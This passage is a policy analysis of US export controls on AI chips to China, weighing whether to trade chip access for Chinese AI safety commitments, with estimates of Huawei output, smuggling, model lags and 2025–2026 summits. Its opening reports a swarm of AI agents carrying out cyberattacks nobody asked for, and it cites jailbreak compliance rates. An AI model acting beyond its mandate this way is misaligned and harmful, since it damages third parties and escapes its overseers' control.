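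In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it making models safe.

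A follower can take longer to catch up than the length of its initial lag. In Gan's baseline, it takes twice as long. Extra compute shortens catch-up time, so chip sales reduce the time that American developers could spend on safety.

Unlike the other arguments for refusing a trade, this one does not depend on Chinese cooperation, so it avoids the commitment problem. The United States does not have to believe any promise, and the controls can give it time even if Beijing considers them hostile.

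The case for refusing depends on American restraint. If American companies respond to a longer lead by racing one another, controls on China will not make anyone more careful. Amodei recognises this problem and wants democratic governments to help companies coordinate, partly because some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and would set speed limits on AI that improves itself. Until such rules exist, a lead gives companies room to be cautious but does not ensure that they will be.

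A lead also protects only against accidents in American laboratories. Chinese developers would reach the same dangerous capabilities later, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic presents these figures as a reason to stay ahead, but they are also a reason to want Chinese commitments. The United States could use its lead to develop and share better safety methods, but Chinese companies would still have to adopt them.

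Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and so has a commercial interest in this debate, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted in response to Amodei's essay. That interest is a reason to check Anthropic's figures, but it does not refute the argument that a close race discourages caution.

### Whether a verified pause would change the answer

In his November essay, Amodei still called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, valued the technology's benefits, and believed that developers could build it safely. He again asked the United States to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

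On 6 December Amodei was more open to a pause. *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes a social media post in which he opposed a unilateral pause by Anthropic or the American industry but supported a truly global, verifiable one that included China. He thought the chances of such a pause were "very low", especially of one that lasted, but that it was worth trying. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports the same condition.

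The two positions are partly compatible, since a pause that binds China removes the fear that an authoritarian state would get ahead while democracies wait. The December post is still a change of emphasis, because in November Amodei had called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible.

In the pause Amodei described, each country would give up its own development in exchange for the other's restraint, not for chips, and each could resume if the other cheated. This avoids much of the asymmetry in trading chips, which cannot be taken back, for commitments that can be broken, though the pause would still need verification.

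Amodei considers a looser slowdown more realistic. Democracies would regulate the pace of their own companies, while chip controls, better security at AI companies and action against distillation would slow China enough to make this feasible. China might also slow itself a little because the Communist Party sees AI as a political threat. The two countries would negotiate limited restraint, such as incident hotlines and bans on the most horrific military uses. The controls would replace most of the agreement, and the United States would seek only commitments that it might get without offering chips in return.

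### Leverage or permanent denial

The third claim is that controls give the United States something to bargain with later. Anthropic predicts that a commanding lead would provide "significant leverage" to encourage Chinese cooperation on AI governance and trade, and says safety talks are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large. On this view, selling chips now for a weak promise would leave the United States with less to offer when a verified agreement became possible.

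The main objection is that leverage which will never be spent is just denial. China has no reason to pay for a relaxation that it does not expect to receive. Suppose relaxation is worth V to China. Let p be the chance, as Beijing sees it, that Washington relaxes the controls if China makes and keeps a commitment, and let q be the chance that Washington relaxes them anyway. The controls then give China an incentive worth

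(p − q)V.

Suppose China values the chips at 20 and would lose 5 by making the commitment. The commitment is then worthwhile for China only if it raises the chance of getting the chips by at least 25 percentage points. When American officials say that the controls are never negotiable, and Beijing believes them, that chance is zero with or without a commitment, so China has no incentive to make one, however badly it wants the chips. Selling chips without asking for an AI commitment also removes the incentive, because China gets the chips either way.

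Beijing has reason to believe the refusal is sincere. Sullivan said "never", and neither the Biden nor the Trump administration presented the chip controls as a way to get a mutual pause. After Amodei's September essay, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking technological hegemony, and ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported criticism from the foreign ministry too.

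Supporters of the controls can reply that the United States could refuse today's offers and still accept a better one later. Since Beijing has not offered a verified limit on training, the United States loses little by waiting, provided that its leverage does not fade. But supporters who argue this way give up the claim that controls should never be negotiable. Washington would also have to say, at least privately, what commitment would be enough, because otherwise Beijing could not tell whether any offer would be accepted.

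Washington could also threaten tighter controls. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. Such a threat can work without delivering more chips. China would keep its commitment so as not to lose access it already has, and the United States could carry out the threat later if China broke that commitment. But the threat works only if complying would spare China the new restrictions. Each time Washington tightens a control without conditions, as it did with rented compute in November 2026, it has one less restriction to threaten.

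A better argument for treating the controls as non-negotiable is that doing so may protect them from blackmail. Once Washington shows that it will trade controls, Beijing has a reason to create problems that it can offer to solve. Rhodium Group interpreted the reversal of the H20 ban partly as an acknowledgement that Chinese pressure works, including pressure through licences for critical raw materials. Feith says the administration shelved the rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies after Beijing threatened retaliation. A firm refusal could discourage such threats, if Beijing believed it. But this argument counts only against relaxing controls under pressure or to settle unrelated trade disputes. Washington could refuse those deals and still state what it would accept for a verified limit on AI.

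The leverage argument therefore supports keeping the controls until China offers enough and then relaxing some of them, rather than refusing permanently. The compute argument justifies demanding a lot in return, especially for tools, but it rules out a trade only if no Chinese commitment can be made credible. The objection weakens the argument about time least, because a lead can be useful even if Beijing never expects a deal. But that argument justifies refusing to trade only while the controls preserve a lead and American developers use it to slow down.

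## The case that American chip leverage is fading

Waiting for a better Chinese offer makes sense only if China will still want American chips when the offer comes. Many critics of the controls doubt that it will. They think the controls lose bargaining value each year, so waiting leaves the United States with less to trade. The controls guarantee Chinese chip designers a home market, and smugglers and foreign data centres supply part of what Washington withholds. Chinese developers are also learning to manage with less compute.

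*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, a spring 2025 commentary from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, supports this case with Huawei's progress in AI chips under American restrictions. TSMC manufactured Huawei's Ascend 910 AI chip in 2019. After the restrictions ended that arrangement, Huawei moved production to mainland China and by 2022 was making the slightly better 910B. Analysts expected the next version, the 910C, to match Nvidia's 2022 chip, the H100, at 60 to 70 percent of the cost. Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway, as Feith points out, but ITIF argues that the controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips.

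Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the best hardware matters less than it did because developers can improve models through better algorithms and more efficient inference. DeepSeek released a competitive model cheaply despite the controls. Countries also gain from spreading AI through their economies, which they can do with smaller models. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese compute, but denies that chips are a permanent chokepoint. One weakness in this argument is that better algorithms also help the country with more chips, which can apply those algorithms on a larger scale.

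### What to do with a shrinking advantage

One response to fading leverage is to make a deal soon, since the United States would have less to bargain with if it held out too long for the best terms. China has not offered a verified limit on training, so a quick deal would probably obtain something weaker, such as shared safety testing or chip declarations.

Others would sell chips without asking for AI commitments, to keep Chinese customers on American technology and fund American research. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that the choice depends on how soon AI will far surpass humans in every cognitive task. If that were only a few years away, delaying China could give the United States a permanent advantage, and strict controls would make sense. If not, the controls mostly give the world's largest chip market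 to Chinese suppliers. Brookings judged in February that AI scaling had "hit a wall", and so favoured looser controls.

Progress since then has made that judgement out of date. By September, Amodei was warning that AI had begun to speed up its own development. By Brookings' test, this is a reason to keep the controls tight. It is also a reason to seek a deal quickly, because a limit on dangerous AI does little good once that AI exists.

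Nvidia also has a commercial interest in selling chips to China, and it reported a $5.5 billion loss from the H20 restrictions. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, called this claim "patently false" in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an autumn 2025 interview. He pointed out that if Washington allows only chips slightly better than China's best, American companies have a reason to exaggerate how good Chinese chips are. McGuire worked on this policy in government, so he is not a neutral judge either, but his calculations rest largely on the companies' own published plans.

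Selling chips to China could increase American leverage later by making Chinese developers dependent on them. Epoch AI, a research group, expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. But according to Brookings, China attached conditions to H200 imports to protect its push for self-reliance. Even if China did become dependent, that would help Washington in a bargain only if Washington were willing to cut off sales over a broken AI promise.

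Chatham House draws a third conclusion, that Washington should stop treating chips as something to withhold or trade. It proposes adding other controls, including compute thresholds for training, limits on who can query powerful models, and identity checks for cloud customers. These controls would make evasion harder but would not replace a bargain. American cloud checks cannot stop a Chinese company from training a model on its own chips in China. A training threshold there would need Beijing's consent, and Washington would have to offer something to get it.

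ITIF would keep the controls on chipmaking tools while selling chips, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) supports this distinction. The Dutch government blocked a sale of ASML's most advanced lithography system to SMIC in 2019. Without the tool controls, SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. The chip controls, by contrast, had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. Evidence that chip leverage is fading therefore doesn't show that the same is true of tools.

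### How many chips China can make

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 range from 200,000, the American commerce secretary's figure, to several million. McGuire cited a press report that Huawei would double its output to 600,000 in 2026. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, which is close to the commerce secretary's estimate.

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Forkast reported in July 2026 that Huawei could make at most 1.6 million Ascend dies, the individual pieces of silicon inside a chip. Each 910C contains two dies, so this is enough for at most 800,000 chips, and Forkast expected actual output to be lower. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, is more optimistic about dies. It forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all this capacity for Huawei's AI chips, it could make tens of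 millions of dies a year.

The number of usable AI chips also depends on yield, the share of chips that work after manufacture, and on how much production capacity goes to AI chips. In his generous case, McGuire assumes that 30 percent of dies work, 75 percent of those survive packaging, and half of capacity goes to AI chips instead of smartphones and other products. About 11 percent of potential output then becomes working AI chips. In his pessimistic case, the figures are 10, 50 and 25 percent, which leave just over 1 percent. The same factories could therefore produce nine times as many AI chips in the generous case as in the pessimistic one.

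Even a working die needs high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI considers this memory the main bottleneck in Huawei's production and does not expect Chinese memory makers to expand fast enough for Huawei to catch Nvidia by 2030. The SemiAnalysis forecast could also be right, because a company can have plenty of dies and too little memory to finish them.

Huawei's own announcements in September 2026 also point to a shortage. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that the company brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. A Taiwanese news report, 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026), quoted Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, as saying that the company could hardly meet demand even within China. Huawei also cut its planned Ascend 960 cluster from 15,488 chips to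 4,096, which experts attributed to limited capacity and memory.

Sources also disagree about the quality of Huawei's chips. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950, Huawei's most powerful chip in 2026, has roughly half the performance of an H100. Tom's Hardware places one version of it, the 950PR, between the H100 and the H200. Numerical precision probably explains much of the difference. The 950PR can do very low-precision, 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia's H100-generation chips do not support directly, so a comparison that includes it favours Huawei. The older 910C reached about 60 percent of an H100's performance in tests by DeepSeek researchers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

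Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, accounting for both the quality and number of chips. Feith's figures put Huawei at about 1 to 2 percent of all American production. McGuire estimated that Huawei would have to make about 200 million chips in 2027 to match Nvidia, which would take about 11 million wafers under his generous assumptions. SemiAnalysis forecasts that SMIC's entire advanced capacity that year will be under 1 million wafers.

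Market shares give a very different picture. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expected Chinese chips to take nearly the whole domestic market. But domestic producers can hold 90 percent of a market that has few foreign chips and still leave many customers without chips. A high share therefore shows that Nvidia has lost sales but doesn't show whether China has enough compute.

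American leverage could fade even if China never matches Nvidia, as long as China can meet enough of its own needs. Brookings notes that Zhipu, a Beijing developer, built its GLM-5 model entirely on domestic chips. In 2025, AI Frontiers cited media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips might be idle, often in badly managed data centres run by state-owned firms. Better management could give China more compute without any American concession. Still, Xu's statement a year later suggests that buyers wanted far more chips than Huawei could make.

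### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Chips that China obtains in violation of export controls reduce what it would offer to have those controls relaxed, and Washington gets nothing in return. In the largest reported case, a shell company illegally obtained more than 2 million TSMC-made chips for Huawei until 2024, according to AI Frontiers. That is ten times the commerce secretary's estimate of Huawei's own production in 2025. Smuggling of finished Nvidia chips is harder to measure because investigators see only the schemes they uncover. The estimate that smuggled chips supplied a third of China's compute by the end of 2025 is therefore much less certain than the production figures.

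*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling of advanced chips to China. The admission went against Nvidia's interest, which makes it valuable evidence that smuggling happens, but it does not show how many chips reach China.

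Renting chips may matter as much as smuggling them. At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, described reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A developer that can rent thousands of current Nvidia chips abroad has less reason to want older ones in China.

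The November 2026 rule on data centres could therefore increase American leverage if the government enforces it, and so could better action against smuggling. AI Frontiers doubted that smugglers could easily keep moving millions of chips, and the Chip Security Act would make diversion harder to hide. People who argue that American leverage is fading often treat these leaks as fixed. Washington can reduce them, though it would find Chinese chip production much harder to control.

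### How far Chinese models trail

People also cite the small gap between American and Chinese models as evidence that chip leverage is fading. Estimates of the gap vary widely. Business Today (2026) reported a finding from Stanford University's AI Index that the gap had "effectively closed". ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gives a later figure. Epoch AI and CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, measured the gap in months instead.

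| Source | Period | Chinese models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, in Business Today | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews.com | June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026, for DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points on its capabilities index. That gap is only about 5 percent of a leading model's score of roughly 150, but it represented four months of progress.

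The measured gap also depends on which tests are used. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat leading American models in public tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found it well behind in hacking. On 41 tasks based on real software flaws, the best American models took full control of the target about 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the American models. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 also included tests that developers could not have trained on, which makes an inflated score less likely.

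Estimates of how far Chinese models lag American ones depend partly on how the lag is defined. New models appear at irregular intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that an analyst can compare the Chinese model with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend line. The first two choices bias the estimate in opposite directions.

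In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported that the assumption that Chinese models lag by a safe six months no longer held in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model from about five months earlier, so in that example the lag had shortened but not disappeared. A week later, Ahmed (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and action against distillation.

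A lag of roughly four to eight months seems more likely than parity, but even parity would not show that China no longer wanted American chips. The House committees attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer distinguish the capabilities China develops itself from those it gets from the United States through smuggled compute, distillation and other channels. They ask what the gap would be if American developers slowed down. A country that relies on copying would then have less to copy and would need more compute of its own to keep advancing. However a model was trained, running it for millions of users also takes chips. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing R1, probably because it lacked the compute to meet demand.

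### When an early trade is better than a late one

Trading early is better if American leverage falls faster than the value of a deal grows over time. A deal could become more valuable if inspectors develop better ways to check Chinese data centres, which would make the same promise more reliable.

Suppose a deal signed today would be worth 100 to the United States, and a year of work on verification would make the same promise worth 25 percent more. If leverage stayed constant, next year's deal would be worth 125. If leverage fell by 10 percent and China offered 10 percent less in return, the deal would be worth 112.5, so waiting would still be better. If leverage and China's offer both fell by 20 percent, the deal would be worth 100, the same as today's. If they fell by more than that, trading now would be better.

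Waiting also leaves the United States without the commitment for a year. If it loses 15 as a result, the break-even decline drops from 20 percent to 8 percent. But the controls continue to slow China during that year, which raises the break-even decline again.

Supporters of the controls argue that American leverage is not declining. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027, and Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. McGuire's comparison, based on 2025 company plans, gave a ratio of 26 for chips due in late 2027. If China's shortage of compute hurts more each year, China should be willing to give up more to end it, and Washington can ask for more by waiting.

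The widening gap lets Washington ask for more only in exchange for chips it is prepared to sell. Huawei's chips will improve while the H200 stays the same. McGuire read Huawei's original plans to mean that its first chip to match the H100, which is similar to the H200, would arrive at the end of 2027. Huawei now plans to release the training version of the Ascend 960 in early 2027. One H200 may therefore go from matching about two Huawei chips to matching one in little more than a year. China would still want H200s if it could not make enough chips itself.

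The best time to trade therefore depends on the concession. The table is a judgement based on these forecasts.

| Concession | Likely change in its value to China | Better time to trade |
|---|---|---|
| H200-class chips | Falls as Huawei's chips improve | Soon |
| High-bandwidth memory | High while it limits Huawei's output, then falls as Chinese production grows | Before Chinese supply catches up |
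| Nvidia's newest chips | Rises while Nvidia improves faster than Huawei | Later |
| Advanced chipmaking tools | Stays high while China cannot make equivalents | Later, if at all |

China might offer a great deal for memory now, but that alone would not justify a sale. Memory could turn dies that Huawei cannot currently use into working AI chips, so selling it could add much more to Chinese compute than its cost suggests. The estimates for unrestricted chip sales raise the same concern about quantity.

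Fading leverage also creates a problem for people who want a quick deal. If China makes a promise in exchange for chips delivered in stages, and both sides expect the later deliveries to lose their value, the deal can unravel from the start. The faster leverage fades, the more urgent a trade becomes and the harder it is to sustain. Washington should therefore use its leverage to obtain things that China cannot take back, such as test results, a full declaration of its chips or months of paused training. It makes less sense to use it for a permanent training cap that only later chip deliveries would enforce.

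### Why leverage may not be enough

Some critics of the controls think the United States already has plenty of leverage over China, and that trust is scarcer. A deal requires both, because Beijing must want what Washington offers and believe that Washington will deliver it. The critics argue that the controls make Washington's promises harder to believe by treating China as an enemy.

The incentive formula (p − q)V captures this trade-off. Suppose relaxation is worth 20 to China, and Beijing thinks a commitment would raise the chance of getting it by 50 percentage points. The incentive is then worth 10. Now suppose a new restriction makes relaxation worth 24 but also makes Beijing less confident that Washington will keep its word, so that a commitment would raise the chance by only 40 points. The incentive drops to 9.6. Tightening the controls would have weakened the American position even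 though it made China want chips more.

Supporters reply that the existing controls have already done most of their diplomatic damage, and that lifting them would not restore trust. They add that a country should disarm as part of a treaty, not before it. This is a good argument against giving chips away to improve relations, but a weaker one for the claim that lost trust never returns. The United States and China fought in Korea in the 1950s, yet the United States granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000.

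Unpredictable controls may do more damage than strict ones. ITIF complained that Washington changed its rules after Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with them. Chatham House called recent policy "inconsistent and mercurial", with the administration relaxing chip controls while Congress tried to tighten them. A Chinese official deciding whether to accept inspectors in return for chips would have to allow for another reversal. Strict controls with a clear and stable condition for lifting them could give that official more confidence than looser controls that changed every few months.

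## What Beijing wants and what relaxations have obtained since 2025

Since April 2025 the United States has banned sales of an AI chip to China and then allowed them again, licensed a better chip, and closed off most rented compute. It obtained money and trade terms for the relaxations, but the published terms included no Chinese commitment on AI. The episodes still show how Washington and Beijing behave when they bargain over chip access.

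| Relaxation | What Washington received | What Washington could undo | What China could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sales, summer 2025 | 15% of the revenue, and a calmer trade relationship | Future sales, but not delivered chips | Its easing of rare-earth controls |
| Suspension of the rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, autumn 2025 | Suspension of new Chinese rare-earth controls | The whole suspension | The whole suspension |
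| H200 sales, from December 2025 | A 25% tariff | Licences, but not delivered chips | Nothing, because it had promised nothing |

### The H20 ban and its reversal

The United States blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, as its trade war with China escalated. By late May it had also restricted exports of chip design software and aircraft parts (Gordon 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*). China could retaliate strongly because it supplies about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic goods. It stopped exporting them and required exporters to apply for licences, which halted some industries in the United States and Europe.

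Washington then eased the controls on software and aircraft parts. Officials said this was necessary to get China to loosen its controls on rare-earth magnets. In July the administration signalled that it would license the H20 again, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China.

Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, thought the administration had added the 15 percent to a decision it had already made as part of the trade truce. If so, Washington's main gain was relief from Chinese pressure. Beijing could resume that pressure at any time, but Washington could not take back the chips, so this trade had the same asymmetry as one for AI commitments.

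The revenue share avoids that problem, because the government collects its share on each sale and China cannot take it back. But Nvidia and AMD owed the money, so the arrangement gave China no reason to change its behaviour. It also gave Washington a financial reason to keep approving sales regardless of what China did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" and suggested extending it to other industries. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, objected that it made American security principles look "negotiable for the right fee".

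### A suspended rule for suspended rare-earth controls

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China announced much broader controls on rare earths in October. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, each government suspended its new measure for a year.

This truce was the most balanced of the exchanges because either government could restore its restrictions within days and neither had handed over a large stock of anything. Goods shipped in the meantime could not be taken back, but they were small compared with what each side could still withhold. Phillips-Robins (2025) pointed out in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that Trump also secured the truce without offering any AI chips.

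China only partly kept the wider truce. By September 2026 it was on course to buy the 25 million tons of soybeans it had promised, but Bessent said it was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods (ChinaTechNews.com, *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington*, 2026). American officials also said rare-earth deliveries were falling short. The United States still agreed to extend the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, and kept its own rule suspended for the same period.

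Tolerating these shortfalls may have been sensible, since a new trade war would have done far more harm than some missing farm purchases. But the decision matters for any deal enforced by a threat to restore controls. In the simple model of chip deliveries, the United States stops delivering as soon as it discovers a breach. In practice, China could respond to a cut-off by withholding rare earths, so Washington might tolerate a moderate breach, and Beijing would know this when deciding how closely to comply.

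### The H200 licences that Beijing did not want used

In December 2025, six weeks after the truce, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. Phillips-Robins, then at the Carnegie Endowment, found no sign that Trump had won anything from China in return. This time the U.S. government would take 25 percent, which it collects as a tariff because the chips have to enter the United States on their way from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to China.

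Phillips-Robins was less alarmed than many critics because Washington still controlled the number of chips. Officials can limit how many chips a licence covers, set its expiry date and revoke it. He suggested holding back each approval until Beijing made progress on something the administration wanted, such as rare-earth shipments. Washington had recently done this in the Middle East. Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates millions of chips in May 2025, but the first approvals took six months and covered only 35,000. One reported reason was that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted Emirati leaders to first make the investments they had promised.

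An AI commitment could have replaced those investments. Instead, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). This allowed sales of up to 750,000 chips, enough to reduce the American compute advantage considerably if China had bought them all.

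Beijing then held up the deliveries itself, blocking the chips at customs. In July an American trade official said that very few had reached China or Hong Kong. More arrived over the following months. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the American government would have collected about $600 million.

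On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

Most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong had probably not been sold in that quarter, because spread over all of them, the $2.4 billion in sales comes to only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Who owns the chips matters because Nvidia could send unsold ones to customers elsewhere, while Washington would find it much harder to recover chips that Chinese companies had already paid for.

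Chinese developers consistently name the shortage of AI chips as their main constraint, and Alibaba and Tencent reportedly pressed their reluctant government to allow H200 imports. But the government also wanted to protect demand for Huawei's chips. The day after Trump's announcement, the Financial Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security was considering asking would-be buyers why Huawei's products could not meet their needs.

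Beijing might also have been holding out for better chips, but rationing seems more likely, since Beijing let some H200s in while stopping larger shipments. A bargain over AI depends on how much the Chinese government values a concession, because the government would have to make the commitment. It seems to value the chips at well below what Alibaba or Tencent would pay for them.

### What three summits produced on AI

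Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. In Beijing in May they talked about working together on shared safety standards, but Stan reports that they reached no agreement. Claims that they signed an AI safety pact there are mistaken. The US trade representative said afterwards that chip controls had not come up.

The first formal AI dialogue took place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying officials held it during the eighth round of trade consultations. At the summit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also lists work on military crisis communications and tariff cuts among the results, but no relaxation of chip controls.

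ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes passages from the two governments' official texts, which differ slightly. The White House refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls it an "AI Dialogue". Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the American wording does not limit the talks to systems that surpass humans. The White House promised another exchange "by November", and the Chinese government promised one "in November".

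Neither the dialogue nor the channel restricts AI development. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the American fact sheet does not define an incident. By mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). A government could therefore keep quiet about a serious incident and argue that it had broken no promise.

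The Trump administration has shown little interest in asking China to promise limits on training. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The lack of a Chinese promise is therefore weak evidence that Beijing would refuse to make one.

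In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set somewhat larger aims for the next meeting, the Shenzhen summit. He said it would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing testing methods would be more useful than another general discussion, though it would not go as far as letting each country's experts test the other's models.

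Six days later, as Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department announced its rule on rented compute, which took effect immediately (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Chinese officials arrived at a summit meant to advance AI cooperation three days after their companies lost most of their legal access to advanced chips abroad.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account summarised in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), both sides pledged to cooperate more on AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, reporting that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and that Trump disclosed a discussion of superintelligence. The guardrails were probably an intention rather than a set of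 rules, since the Chinese account mentions only cooperation.

The summit also produced a statement that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government explained how this would work. Such a promise would be very hard to verify, because an outsider watching a strike cannot easily tell whether a person or a machine chose the target.

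It is unclear whether the separate AI dialogue promised for November took place. It was still due on 17 November, and the presidents' discussion two days later may have been meant to serve as that dialogue. China Money Network's account of the summit mentions neither a separate session nor an exchange of testing methods. The only clear results are therefore the presidents' general statements.

Chips were a secondary dispute at the Shenzhen summit, and there is no sign that either side offered to trade them for AI commitments. Trump seemed to distinguish between the most advanced chips, which he would keep restricting, and less advanced ones, which American companies could continue to sell. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on advanced technology, rare earths or tariffs. China's commerce ministry had threatened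 countermeasures over the new American restrictions. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

### Beijing's case against relying on American access

American critics of a trade worry that China would take the chips and then withdraw its promise. Chinese officials have a similar worry about the United States, because Washington has repeatedly withdrawn access to American technology. The H20 ban and the November rule on rented compute both ended access that US rules had allowed. A Chinese company that has written its software for Nvidia's chips, or spent heavily on a project in a Malaysian data centre, cannot recover that investment when its access ends.

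The risk of a cut-off is also greater than past reversals suggest, because several parts of the American government can cause one. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Beijing saw divisions inside the administration as a cause of the latest restrictions. The Democrats won Congress in the November elections, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected them to press for stricter chip controls from January. Even if Xi trusted Trump, he could not assume that Trump's promises would hold under these pressures.

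Some American officials have said they want China to become dependent on American technology. When the H20 returned in July 2025, Lutnick explained that the United States should sell enough chips for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". A Chinese official could reasonably treat this as a warning, since dependence would make China easier to threaten.

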